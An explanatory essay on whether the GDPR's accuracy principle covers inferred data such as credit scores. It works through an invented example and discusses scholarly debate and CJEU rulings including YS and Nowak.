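# The GDPR's accuracy principle and algorithmic scores: when is a judgement about a person accurate enough?

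## What the accuracy principle requires and how a credit score is made

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's general law on the use of information about people, and has applied since 25 May 2018. One of its seven principles is accuracy, which requires organisations to make sure that the information they use about a person is correct. This duty is easy to understand for an address or a date of birth, but harder to apply to a credit score, a number that estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt. Suppose Anna has always paid her bills on time, but a company that sells credit scores gives her a poor one because people with files like hers have often failed to pay. Is her score "inaccurate" in law, so that she can demand its correction?

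Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom it calls the data subject. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for their accuracy. A credit bureau, such as SCHUFA in Germany, collects payment data on people and sells scores to lenders and traders. The bureau is the controller for the scores it computes, and a bank that buys a score is the controller for its own use of it. Article 4 also defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their economic situation or reliability, and this plainly includes credit scoring.

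A score is also an inference, a word that the GDPR doesn't define. In *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) define an inference, which they also call an opinion, as an assertion about someone that results from putting known facts through "some interpretative framework to produce new, probable facts". The framework is the method, such as a doctor's training or a statistical formula.

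### The wording of Article 5(1)(d)

The GDPR states its accuracy principle in one sentence. Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

The GDPR does not define "accurate", and Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius remark that courts and scholars have made little effort to define it. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2014 that the word generally means accurate as to a matter of fact. That definition is enough to deal with a misspelt name, but it helps less with a probability, because nobody can check Anna's chance of repaying against the facts.

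The requirement that data be "where necessary, kept up to date" covers statements that were once true. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives scientific records as an example of data that need no updating, but credit files do need it. If Anna pays off a loan in March and her file still lists it as open in June, the entry is wrong, even though it was correct when the bank reported it.

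The phrase "every reasonable step" limits the effort a controller must make to find and correct errors. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest weighing the harm that inaccurate data could do to the data subject against the financial, organisational and social burden of greater accuracy. The requirement at the start of the sentence, that data be accurate, has no such limit, so a careful controller can still hold inaccurate data.

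The phrase "having regard to the purposes" qualifies the word "inaccurate", so the same data can be accurate enough for one use but not for another. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a sequenced genome with a few wrong data points per million. It is accurate for identifying a person, because so few errors don't affect the match. From this they conclude that the purpose also determines how much accuracy the law demands. This matters for credit scores because lenders use them for purposes as different as setting a shopping limit and refusing a mortgage.

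### The provisions that depend on it

Article 16 gives the data subject the right to rectification, which means she can have the controller correct inaccurate personal data about her and complete incomplete data. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, treats completion as the remedy for some records that are correct but leave something out. According to the journal article *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, the data subject must bring objectively verifiable evidence that her replacement data are accurate. A receipt can show that a debt was paid, but it is hard to think of a document that would show that a probability is accurate.

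While the accuracy of data is in dispute, Article 18 lets the data subject demand that the controller, with few exceptions, only store the data until it has had time to check them. Article 19 obliges the controller to pass corrections on to those who received the data, which is important when a bureau has already sold a faulty record to several lenders. Helbing reads Article 19 as covering only corrections that a data subject has requested. But he argues that if a controller discovers a significant error itself, the principles of accuracy and fairness oblige it to make reasonable efforts to tell the recipients.

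The accountability duty in Article 5(2) supports these rights by requiring a controller to comply with the principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. A bureau therefore needs some evidence that what it sells is accurate, but Article 5(2) does not specify what would count as evidence for a prediction.

Recital 71 is the closest the GDPR comes to a standard for how accurate a score must be. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They do not bind by themselves, although the EU Court of Justice sometimes refers to them in data protection cases (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019, *The European Union general data protection regulation*). Recital 71 accompanies Article 22, the GDPR's rule on decisions that a machine takes alone, and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under it, a controller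 should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, correct the factors that lead to inaccuracies, and keep the risk of errors to a minimum. The recital therefore covers the method of profiling as well as the facts in a person's file, but it contains no error rate and no test of what is "appropriate". Hoofnagle and colleagues describe parts of the GDPR as principles-based regulation, vague in places and aspirational in tone, and that description fits recital 71.

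### From the 1970s to the Digital Omnibus

The accuracy principle is much older than the GDPR. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace it to the first European data protection statutes of the 1970s, including Sweden's of 1973, and to a list of fair practices proposed in a US government report the same year. Hoofnagle and colleagues recount that the United States then applied those practices in earnest only to government and credit reporting, while European legislators extended them to nearly everyone who handles personal data. The principle entered the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1980, and the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a common directive because it feared that diverging national laws would hinder the internal market. After five years of negotiation, the proposal became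 the 1995 Data Protection Directive, from which the GDPR inherited the principle. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius call it "the crocodile of data protection" because it has changed so little over the decades.

A pending reform would again leave the accuracy principle unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, lists changes to the definition of personal data, the rule on reusing data for new purposes, transparency and access, data breach reporting, and Article 22. It lists no changes to Articles 5(1)(d), 16 or 18.

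Some of the changes could still affect scores indirectly. The accuracy principle covers only personal data, so it would apply to less information if the definition of personal data were narrowed. Access also matters, because a person who cannot see her file will rarely find the mistakes in it. A February draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would let a controller charge for an access request or refuse it if it can demonstrate that the requester has an abusive intention, such as a plan to provoke a refusal and then claim damages.

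None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. In June, a draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee would have deleted several of the proposed relaxations of the rules (Tar, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). By December, the talks in Parliament had paused over a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group, according to the Swedish business federation (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

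### How a credit bureau makes a score

Bureaus keep the details of their formulas secret, but the general procedure is well known. Banks, telephone companies and online shops report contracts, repayments and defaults to the bureau, which may add entries from public registers, such as insolvencies. The bureau matches each entry to a person by name, date of birth and address. It then derives characteristics from the resulting file, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of missed payments.

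The bureau's statisticians then turn to past borrowers. They take a large group of people whose files they can reconstruct as of some earlier date and whose later conduct they know. They choose a definition of failure, for example a payment more than 90 days late within the following year, and work out which characteristics distinguished the people who failed from the people who paid. A common tool is logistic regression. It gives each characteristic a weight and adds the weights up, and the sum is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, meaning the chance that a person repays divided by the chance that she does not. A very small formula of this type, with invented weights, could look like this:

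log-odds = 3.5 − 1.5 × (missed payments) − 0.9 (if the oldest account is under two years old) − 0.4 × (credit applications in the past six months)

To score someone new, the bureau puts her characteristics into the formula. She need not be one of the past borrowers, and usually isn't. A man with a long, clean record and no recent applications gets 3.5, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 and a 97% probability of repaying. Anna has missed no payments either, but she avoided credit until last year and has since applied for it twice. She therefore gets 3.5 − 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.8, or odds of about 6 to 1 and a probability of 86%. The calculation already includes her clean payment record, which spares her the deduction for missed payments but doesn't reduce the other two. The bureau may sell the percentage or convert it into points on a scale.

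The effect of a score depends on the lender's cut-off, the score at which it switches from granting credit to refusing it. Suppose a lender earns €100 on a loan that is repaid and loses €900 on one that is not. Lending is profitable only if the probability of repayment *p* satisfies 100*p* > 900(1 − *p*), or *p* > 90%. At Anna's 86%, the lender would lose about €40 per loan on average, so it turns her down. A second lender, which charges more and earns €300 on a repaid loan, breaks even at 75% and accepts her. Real lenders usually also consider other information, such as income. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that scores are also used outside lending, for example by landlords who treat them as a sign of general financial reliability.

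The first lender may be acting rationally and still be wrong about most of the people it refuses at Anna's score. If the 86% estimate is right, about six in seven of them would have repaid. The lender will not find out which ones, because it never made the loans.

### Where a score can go wrong

An error can lie in the input facts, in the framework used to interpret them, or in the resulting statement about the person, and the law treats these three kinds of error very differently.

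Input errors are the familiar kind, such as a debt that belongs to a namesake or a repayment the bank forgot to report. Suppose the bureau assigns a stranger's missed payment to the man with the clean record. His log-odds fall from 3.5 to 2.0 and his probability from 97% to 88%, just under the first lender's cut-off. Among millions of files, a single wrong entry has almost no effect on the weights, and some enthusiasts for big data have dismissed such errors for that reason. Hoofnagle and colleagues see the GDPR's correction rights as contradicting that view. Nobody seriously disputes that the accuracy principle covers the input facts. The ICO has said so specifically about credit scoring, in guidance that Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite. The man's remedy is to have his file corrected and his score recalculated.

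The interpretative framework can be wrong even when every fact in the file is true. The past borrowers may be too unlike today's applicants, or the statisticians may have left out something important. For example, people with short records may once have defaulted often but rarely do now, so that the deduction for a young account should be 0.3 but the formula still uses 0.9. With the correct deduction, Anna's probability of repaying would be 92%, and the first lender would accept her. She cannot show this from her own papers, because the evidence is in the outcomes of thousands of other people, which the bureau holds. Statisticians look for it with group measures such as calibration, the match between predicted and actual repayment rates. This kind of error also affects everyone with a young account, whereas a misfiled debt harms one person. Recital 71 addresses the method, but whether Article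 5(1)(d) also covers it depends on whether a framework can be "accurate enough" for its context, in Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's phrase.

The accuracy of the statement itself depends largely on how the user words it. "Of a hundred people with files like Anna's, about 86 repay" may be true, but a landlord who glances at her score and writes "Anna is a bad payer" in a tenant file has created a new and inaccurate record. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrate the danger with *Khelili v. Switzerland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2011. Swiss police had recorded a woman as a prostitute because of business cards they found on her. The label was an inference, and it turned out to be wrong. If the record had not indicated how the police arrived at it, any other agency that opened the file would have taken it for an established fact.

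Anna's complaint that she always pays does not obviously fit any of this. Her file already shows her clean record, so it contains no input error. She has no evidence against the formula, and an 86% chance of repaying is compatible with her repaying every debt she takes on. To call her score inaccurate, she would have to argue that a probability about one person can be wrong, and that data protection law applies when it is.

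## The argument that an inference can be inaccurate

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius make the argument Anna needs. They say that the accuracy principle already applies to inferences, and that a person can challenge an inference by challenging the method behind it. Other scholars reply that the two misread the law, or that a data subject could hardly ever use such a right in practice.

### Facts, frameworks and "accurate enough"

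Their definition of an inference, as known facts put through an interpretative framework, is wide. It covers a doctor's diagnosis, a civil servant's legal analysis of a residence application, and a politician's belief that a rival once collaborated with the communist regime. The framework can be laid down by the state, as it is for the civil servant, or exist only in someone's head, as it does for the politician. An assertion with no facts behind it is a fiction, not an inference. The definition also covers nearly everything that software works out about a person, since the only such results it excludes are logically certain ones. It includes cases that combine software with human judgement, such as iBorderCtrl, a project in which software would assess from an interview whether a traveller to the EU was telling the truth, and border guards would question anyone it flagged.

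A credit score therefore belongs in the same category as a diagnosis, and Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue mostly from medical examples. Nobody disputes that the facts must be accurate, so their argument concerns the framework. It rests on two premises.

One argument is that the GDPR never demands complete accuracy, as the genome example illustrates. If the law tolerates some error even in statements of fact, the uncertainty of opinions is no reason to exempt them from the accuracy principle.

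The other premise is that frameworks differ in reliability. A doctor's diagnosis, based on years of medical school and practice, is generally more accurate than a layperson's, based on common knowledge. The difference matters enough that Britain punishes people who impersonate doctors, under the Medical Act 1983.

From these premises they conclude that one can ask of any framework whether it produces information that is "accurate enough" in a given context. Courts already ask a similar question in negligence cases, because clinicians have a duty to use methods their profession accepts. A doctor who diagnosed broken ribs by smell would be using an unsound method, and Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the diagnosis would not be accurate enough for the GDPR either.

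It is harder to say where the threshold lies. Because the GDPR applies to almost every sector, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would take guidance from each sector's existing standards, so that medical law informs the treatment of medical opinions. Where a sector has no standard, the threshold depends on context. In a summary for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they explain that this means weighing the rights and interests of everyone involved. In Anna's case, a court would first look for an accepted standard of credit scoring. If it found none, it would have to weigh her interest in a fair chance of a loan against what a better formula would cost the bureau and its customers. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not say how much weight each factor deserves or give a maximum error rate.

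### The objection that opinions describe no reality

The best-known objection comes from German legal commentary. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius attribute it to Tobias Herbst, among others. Herbst argues that an opinion can be neither accurate nor inaccurate, because it depends on a framework of interpretation and so there is no objective reality to compare it with.

They answer that Herbst assumes a clear line between facts and opinions where none exists. No framework gives certainty, but some give reliable information more often than others.

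This answer works well for diagnoses. Calling a doctor reliable means that when she diagnoses a broken rib, an X-ray usually confirms it. Anyone who accepts that doctors diagnose more reliably than laypeople has therefore accepted that diagnoses describe something real. Herbst is right that someone has to interpret the evidence, but that doesn't mean there is no fact for the interpretation to get wrong.

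The answer fails for opinions that no observation could confirm or refute. If a manager writes that a colleague is dull company, no amount of training would make that judgement more reliable, because there is no result to check it against. *Opinions and Data Protection*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, similarly separates purely subjective impressions, such as that someone looked angry one morning, from beliefs about an objective fact, such as that someone is a compulsive liar. Such a belief can be correct or incorrect. Biasin's short survey of the debate, *Why accuracy needs further exploration in data protection* (2021), cites the Commission's text as opposing Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, but on this point the text supports them for a large class of opinions.

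A credit score falls mostly on the factual side of that distinction. Anna will either repay her next loan or default on it, and the bureau can count how many borrowers with her score repaid. Calling her "a poor risk" adds a judgement about how much risk is too much, which repayment records cannot settle. German courts have nonetheless treated the score itself as a value judgement.

The reply is weaker where Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius write, as they often do, of frameworks that people *trust* to be reliable. The penalty for impersonating a doctor is evidence that people trust doctors, but not of how often doctors are right. This difference matters little for established medicine, which has a great deal of research behind it, but it matters more for a new scoring formula. Lenders' willingness to buy the score shows that they find it useful, but only a comparison with actual repayments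 would show how often it is right.

### From an unreliable method to an inaccurate record

Even if some frameworks are more reliable than others, Article 5(1)(d) requires *personal data* to be accurate, and a framework is not personal data. Showing that a method is unreliable does not prove that a particular record is false. A layperson who diagnoses broken ribs by smell will sometimes be right by luck, and the record will then be true even though the method is worthless. A competent doctor will sometimes be wrong, so a reliable method can also produce a false record.

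The same gap appears in credit scoring. If the bureau's formula deducts too much for a young account, Anna gets 86% instead of 92%, but the man with the long, clean record gets 97% either way. An expert report that exposed the faulty weight would show that Anna's score is inaccurate but not that his is, so a person who challenges a framework has to show that the fault affected her own result.

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not explain how to close this gap, but there are at least two ways to do it. One is to treat the score as a claim about what a sound method would yield. If a sound method gives Anna 92%, a record that puts her at 86% is false, and she can ask for the right number. But she must first know what that number is, and the evidence for it is in the bureau's files.

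The other is to treat "accurate enough" as a duty on the controller. In *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (2024), Andreas Häuselmann and Bart Custers note that a controller bears the burden of proving that it complies with the principles in Article 5, whereas a data subject who invokes Article 16 has to prove the inaccuracy herself. A clinic that diagnosed by smell could not meet its burden, even for a patient whose rib turned out to be broken. Nobody would have to show that a particular diagnosis was false. Article 5(1)(d) allows erasure as well as correction, so the clinic could delete the diagnosis without anyone knowing the true one. This route is easier for the data subject, but she may gain less from it. If the bureau deletes Anna's score without replacing it, a lender that insists on a score will still turn her down.

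A result can be false even if the method behind it is sound. Suppose that the Swiss police in *Khelili* had been right nine times out of ten when they inferred someone's occupation from a business card. The label "prostitute" would still have been wrong about Ms Khelili. The "accurate enough" test is therefore best understood as a minimum standard for the method, applied in addition to comparing the record with the facts. When a lender uses a prediction before the outcome is known, that comparison isn't yet possible, so only the method can be tested.

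### Whether the principle should apply to opinions at all

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius also defend their reading on moral grounds. The accuracy principle exists to protect people from the consequences of a false picture of them, and organisations often judge people by opinions. Losing a mortgage harms a person just as much whether the cause is a bad inference or a wrong date.

They consider an economic and a legal version of the objection that the accuracy principle is superfluous for inferences. The economic version is that a company such as an insurer loses money on inaccurate opinions and will try to avoid them anyway. The legal version is that other laws already require accuracy in some fields, such as biomedical research. They reply that a superfluous duty does no harm, and that both versions hold only in particular sectors.

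A superfluous duty is not necessarily harmless, since a company may have to document its compliance twice. The point about sectors is stronger, as lending shows. A lender's profit depends on how well the formula works on average. The lender can see the money it loses when borrowers default, but it never finds out which applicants it wrongly refused and would have profited from. Its financial incentive to correct errors is therefore weakest for these applicants, who are harmed most by them.

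A more serious objection is that a strict duty of accuracy would interfere with free expression. In *Kubaszewski v. Poland* (2010), a local councillor had publicly accused fellow councillors of money laundering. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that the allegation was harsh but held that politicians must be able to make such claims in public debate. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius respond that the duty is not strict, because the degree of accuracy required depends on context and a wide margin of error can be acceptable in political speech. The GDPR also lets member states make exceptions for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression.

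This protects the politician, but a bureau may try to claim the same leniency by presenting its scores as opinions. Häuselmann and Custers doubt that a controller can rely on freedom of expression for inferences that AI generates. Unlike the politician, a bureau also sells its statements privately to people who will act on them, and the person concerned often has no chance to answer. If context determines how accurate a statement must be, these circumstances support a higher standard.

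### A new right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), want to protect people in Anna's position but think existing law does not. They call inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have weaker rights to see, correct and delete inferences than data they supply themselves. On their reading, the EU Court of Justice has confined data protection law to the inputs of an assessment, notably in *Nowak*, about an exam script, and *YS*, about residence applications. They write that the accuracy principle, too, "seem[s] to only apply to input data".

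They suggest that this may not change soon, because somebody who applies for a loan asks the bank to assess her, and a right to rewrite the assessment would defeat its purpose. Anna may see herself as a reliable borrower, but the bank has freedom of contract and will not have to adopt her view. For exams and residence permits, the Court could point to appeal procedures outside data protection law. People assessed by private companies often have no such procedure, which worries Wachter and Mittelstadt.

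Wachter and Mittelstadt also distinguish inferences by whether anyone can verify them. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie owns a home, Jessie can prove the error and have it corrected, but Jade has no comparable way to disprove a prediction that Jade will default on a loan within five years. Gianclaudio Malgieri, whom they cite, argued in 2016 that predictions about a person are personal data only if they are true or certain, which would put predictions like the one about Jade outside the GDPR. Hans-Georg Kamann and Martin Braun take the opposite view, because an inference can affect someone just as much when nobody can verify it. Their position is more persuasive, since under Malgieri's a company could avoid the GDPR by making its statements about people less certain.

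To fill the gap, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk inferences". An inference could be high-risk because it invades privacy or damages reputation, or because it is hard to verify but used for important decisions. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave open whether an inference must meet both conditions or only one. They count a decision as important if it has legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a human takes part in it.

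Before using such inferences at scale, a controller would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. It would also have to disclose any counterintuitive connections, such as one between creditworthiness and the way people click on a website. Afterwards, the data subject could contest the inference and offer further information. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite Germany's former rules on credit scoring as a precedent.

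The requirement of reliable methods is close to the "accurate enough" test, so the two pairs of scholars disagree here mainly about whether the GDPR already contains such a requirement. The requirement that an inference be *acceptable* goes further, because a bureau might prove that clicking behaviour predicts default very well and still have no good reason to use that behaviour. Jiahong Chen has argued that high accuracy can itself disadvantage people, and no accuracy test would prevent that.

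In another respect the proposed right is modest, because the company may keep its assessment after hearing the objection. Anna would learn how the bureau justifies its formula and could point out that she had avoided credit by choice, but she could not insist on a new score.

Häuselmann and Custers think that Wachter and Mittelstadt are wrong about both the problem and the solution, and that they read the Court's rulings out of context. An examinee should not be able to correct his answers after the exam, but that does not mean that opinions in general cannot be corrected. They argue that nothing in the GDPR's wording or its preparatory documents limits the right to rectification to inputs.

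They expect that, under the new right, companies would routinely declare their methods reliable, because saying anything else would mean admitting a breach of the accuracy principle. A company could then answer every complaint by pointing to its own declaration. This is a fair objection to a system that relies on companies' word. But Wachter and Mittelstadt call for legally binding verification, and the objection is much weaker if a regulator or an independent auditor can test the declaration against the company's data.

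### What a data subject could prove

Häuselmann and Custers agree with Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius that the law covers inferences, but they have doubts about proof. They piece together their standard for rectification, objectively verifiable evidence, from several sources, including rulings about a person's ethnicity, a date of birth and the date a school removed a pupil from its register. They concede that such entries may differ significantly from inferred data, so a court might not apply the standard to a score. If it did, three problems would follow.

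**The verifiability problem** affects predictions. Nobody can check today whether Jade will default within five years, so the controller can refuse her request for lack of proof. Häuselmann and Custers add that predictions are likely to be inaccurate because they are probabilistic. This goes too far, because an uncertain forecast, such as Anna's 86%, can still be good.

Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove draw a different conclusion from the same difficulty in *The Prediction Society* (2023). They argue that a prediction is neither true nor false until the event has happened, so it cannot be inaccurate, and that the law should ask whether predictions are fair and whether they cause unwarranted harm. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy in data protection law was never simply a matter of true or false. They distinguish absolute accuracy, which is agreement with the facts, from relative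 accuracy, which is the degree of correctness that a purpose requires. A film recommendation can be wrong quite often without breaching the law, whereas a decision about a loan or a job requires a high level of accuracy. In their view, guidance on how high that level must be is missing.

Their reply is convincing as an account of Article 5(1)(d), which refers to purposes, but it fits badly with their own standard of proof. If accuracy is a matter of degree, a data subject should be able to show that a method isn't accurate enough, for instance with statistics about many borrowers, without having to prove what she herself will do in five years.

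**The objectivity problem** concerns subjective states, especially emotions. Companies sell software that infers a person's emotions from her face, voice or pulse, usually by sorting them into six basic categories such as anger and happiness. Only she knows what she felt. Yet Häuselmann and Custers point out that if she says she was not angry, her statement is also subjective and does not count as objectively verifiable evidence. She therefore cannot prove the inference wrong, even though it may well rest on less information than she has.

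A 2020 study by Damian Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial programs that recognise emotions from faces. Their accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, and they did worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones. A woman whom such a program had labelled angry could not prove what she had felt, but under the "accurate enough" test she could use these figures to argue that an employer should not rely on a method that fails so often. The figures themselves depend on someone's earlier decision about what each face expresses, so they are less reliable than a count of repaid loans.

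**The awareness problem** is practical, because people can't dispute inferences they don't know about. When a company collects data directly from a person, it does not have to tell her each inference it later draws from that data. She can ask for a copy of her data, and the EU Court of Justice has held that this includes data the company generated itself. But Häuselmann and Custers cite empirical research by Custers and Anne-Sophie Heijne which found that companies often treat inferences as trade secrets and withhold them. Credit scores are less hidden than most inferences, since many people know they have one, but the weights behind the scores are less visible.

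Scholars have suggested two ways around these problems. Jef Ausloos, Michael Veale and René Mahieu propose that a controller with good reasons to reject a correction should keep its own version, add the data subject's, and take both into account. This would need little new law, because Article 16 already mentions a "supplementary statement". Häuselmann and Custers object that it is unclear what a controller must do with such a statement. A loan officer might read Anna's note about why her credit history is short, but a formula with three variables cannot take it into account.

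They would instead reverse the burden of proof. The joint proposal would add a paragraph to Article 16 that lets a person contest any inference a machine has drawn about her. The controller would then have to stop using the inference or change it as she asks, unless the controller could demonstrate that its own interests prevail. Häuselmann's doctoral thesis, *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI* (2024), had already identified 55 legal problems with AI and selected the standard of verifiability as one of six to solve.

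This would put the burden on the party that has the evidence, which is a clear improvement for Anna. But the wording creates two problems. A bureau could win by showing a strong commercial interest, without showing that the score is accurate. And if it lost and wanted to keep using the score, it would have to record whatever figure Anna had asked for, whether 92% or 99%, although she has no better evidence for her figure than the bureau has for its own. A duty to show that the method is accurate enough, and to recalculate the score if it isn't, would avoid both problems.

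### Accuracy or data quality

Dimitrova (2021), in *The rise of the personal data quality principle*, finds the argument of Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius convincing but would place their framework within a wider legal principle of data quality. The accuracy of a system's inputs and outputs would be one part of that principle. The other parts would be how an organisation collects and presents the data, the quality of its model, and how it applies that model to individuals.

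Her reason is that each piece of data can be correct while the whole is misleading. One of her examples is a German passport that gave a man's birth name after the abbreviation "GEB", for "born". Everything in the passport was true, but foreign officials sometimes took "GEB" for part of his name and entered it on his visas. In another case, Danish police converted phone location data from several telecoms companies into a single format. The companies' data seem to have been accurate, but the conversion introduced errors and lost some of the data. As a result, the police miscalculated the whereabouts of some suspects, and some criminal cases had to be reopened.

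Dimitrova finds some signs of the wider principle in the legislation. The GDPR lists the data protection principles that multinational groups must include in their internal rules on data transfers, and the list has "data quality" where one would expect "accuracy". The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, used "quality" for training data and design choices and "accuracy" for the performance of the finished system. If lawmakers use the words this way, a faulty formula is a defect of quality, and only its results are inaccurate.

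The legislative history also weighs against her argument. The 1995 directive listed accuracy and several other principles under the heading "principles relating to data quality". The GDPR dropped that heading and mentions data quality only once, in a provision on corporate transfers, which is weak support for a new general principle. A person who complains about a score will have a stronger case if they rely on Article 5(1)(d) itself, as the argument of Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius allows.

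Dimitrova is more persuasive about the limits of professional standards. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius can appeal to medicine because it has tested methods, but no such body of knowledge exists for some frameworks. Dimitrova's example is the risk indicators that officials use to screen travellers, which regulators and executive officers draw up themselves. She questions whether an algorithm can always be of scientifically proven quality. In such a field there may be no accepted method to compare the framework with, so the "accurate enough" test would rest on context alone.

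Dimitrova's account of rectification also helps with the problem that a framework is not personal data. She separates a model's abstract criteria, their application to one person, and the resulting inference. On a strict reading of Article 16, Anna cannot demand that the bureau correct the criteria, because the deduction for young accounts is the same for everyone and does not concern her in particular. But she can ask the bureau to re-examine how it applied the criteria to her file and to correct the resulting score. Dimitrova argues that if the bureau then discovers that the deduction is too large, its accountability duty may require it to change the formula, which would benefit everyone else with a young account. When Dimitrova wrote, no court had confirmed that a single request could have this effect.

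## What the EU Court of Justice has said about accuracy

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has the final say on what the GDPR means, but national courts decide disputes between people and companies. A national court that is unsure about a point of EU law sends the CJEU questions, then decides the case after receiving the answers. The CJEU's statements about accuracy therefore depend on what national judges have asked. Six of its judgments, from 2014 to 2025, answer parts of Anna's question. The two oldest interpret the 1995 directive, whose accuracy rule had almost the same wording as Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR.

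### A legal analysis that the applicant cannot correct

In the Netherlands, an official who handles an application for a residence permit writes an internal note, called a minute, to explain the proposed decision. The minute lists the applicant's details and statements and the relevant law, then applies the law to the facts in a "legal analysis". The analysis can be a few sentences or several pages long, and in a thorough one the official also discusses whether the applicant's statements are credible. Until July 2009, applicants could get the minute on request. The minister ended this because there were too many requests, applicants often misread the analyses, and officials had begun to write less down.

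Three applicants, known as YS, M and S, asked for their minutes anyway. The ministry had refused YS a permit and had given M and S permits without giving reasons. M's minute might have shown why the ministry did not consider M a refugee.

In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the CJEU held that the details about an applicant are personal data but that the legal analysis in itself is not. The Court described the analysis as, at most, information about how the authority applied the law to the applicant's situation (paragraph 40). The applicant can check the accuracy of the facts behind the analysis and have them rectified, but she cannot do the same with the analysis itself (paragraph 45). She is entitled to a full and intelligible summary of those facts so that she can look for mistakes (paragraph 59).

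A credit bureau could argue that its score is likewise an analysis, and that Anna may correct only the facts in her file. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the case much as the bureau would, whereas Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) found it disappointing only "at first glance" and thought it left room for effective access to minutes in future. The comparison with a score is weak, though, because a score predicts whether Anna herself will repay, while the analysis in the case concerned what the law provides about who qualifies for a permit.

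An official's view that an applicant is lying is much closer to a score, because it is an inference about the applicant. In paragraph 48, the CJEU accepted that a legal analysis can contain personal data, but it did not discuss findings about credibility separately or say whether they are personal data.

### Wrong answers and mixed-up scripts

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times. He challenged the last result without success and then asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not regard as personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed and refused to investigate. Nowak lost in three courts before the Irish Supreme Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

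Nowak won at the CJEU. In paragraph 34 of *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the court said that personal data can be subjective as well as objective and can take the form of "opinions and assessments". The information only has to relate to the person through its content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comments meet this test because they record what the examiner thought of the candidate's performance and can affect the candidate's career. A credit score easily meets it too. It describes how Anna is likely to behave, the bureau produces it to evaluate her, and it can lead a lender to refuse her a loan.

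*Nowak* also weakens the reasoning in *YS*, where the Court supported its narrow definition of personal data by pointing out that an applicant could not have a legal analysis rectified. In paragraph 46 of *Nowak*, the Court said that exam scripts and comments do not stop being personal data merely because the candidate would then have rights of access and rectification. The Court did not overrule *YS*, and cited it as a contrasting case. But after *Nowak*, a bureau can no longer argue that a score falls outside data protection law just because it is an assessment.

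Under paragraph 53, the key passage on accuracy, whether data are accurate and complete depends on the purpose for which they were collected. An exam is meant to establish what the candidate knew at the time. Wrong answers are good evidence of that, so they are accurate data, and the candidate has no right to correct them afterwards.

Paragraph 54 gives examples of inaccuracy. The institute might mix up two scripts and attribute another candidate's answers to Nowak, or lose some of his pages. A comment might also not accurately record what the examiner thought of his answers.

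### Which side of the line a badly built score falls on

Most of these examples have a close equivalent in credit scoring. The last row of the table adds a case the Court did not discuss.

| In an exam | In a credit file | Accurate under *Nowak*? |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate gave a wrong answer | The borrower really did miss a payment | Yes |
| The institute mixed up two scripts | The bureau recorded a namesake's debt | No |
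| Pages of the script are missing | A repayment is missing from the file | No |
| A comment misstates the examiner's view | The formula gave 86% but the file shows 68% | No |
| The examiner used a faulty answer key | The formula deducts too much for a young account | Not decided |

Suppose the correct answer to question 7 is C, but the examiner's key gives B. The mark then records the result of applying the key but is wrong about what the candidate knew. Anna's 86% contains the same kind of error if the formula deducts 0.9 for her young account when the evidence supports deducting only 0.3.

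The bureau's best argument comes from the Court's example of the misstated comment. The Court compared the comment with the examiner's own view and did not ask whether that view was right. If the same applies to scores, the bureau only has to record its formula's output correctly, and a correctly recorded score would be accurate however bad the formula was.

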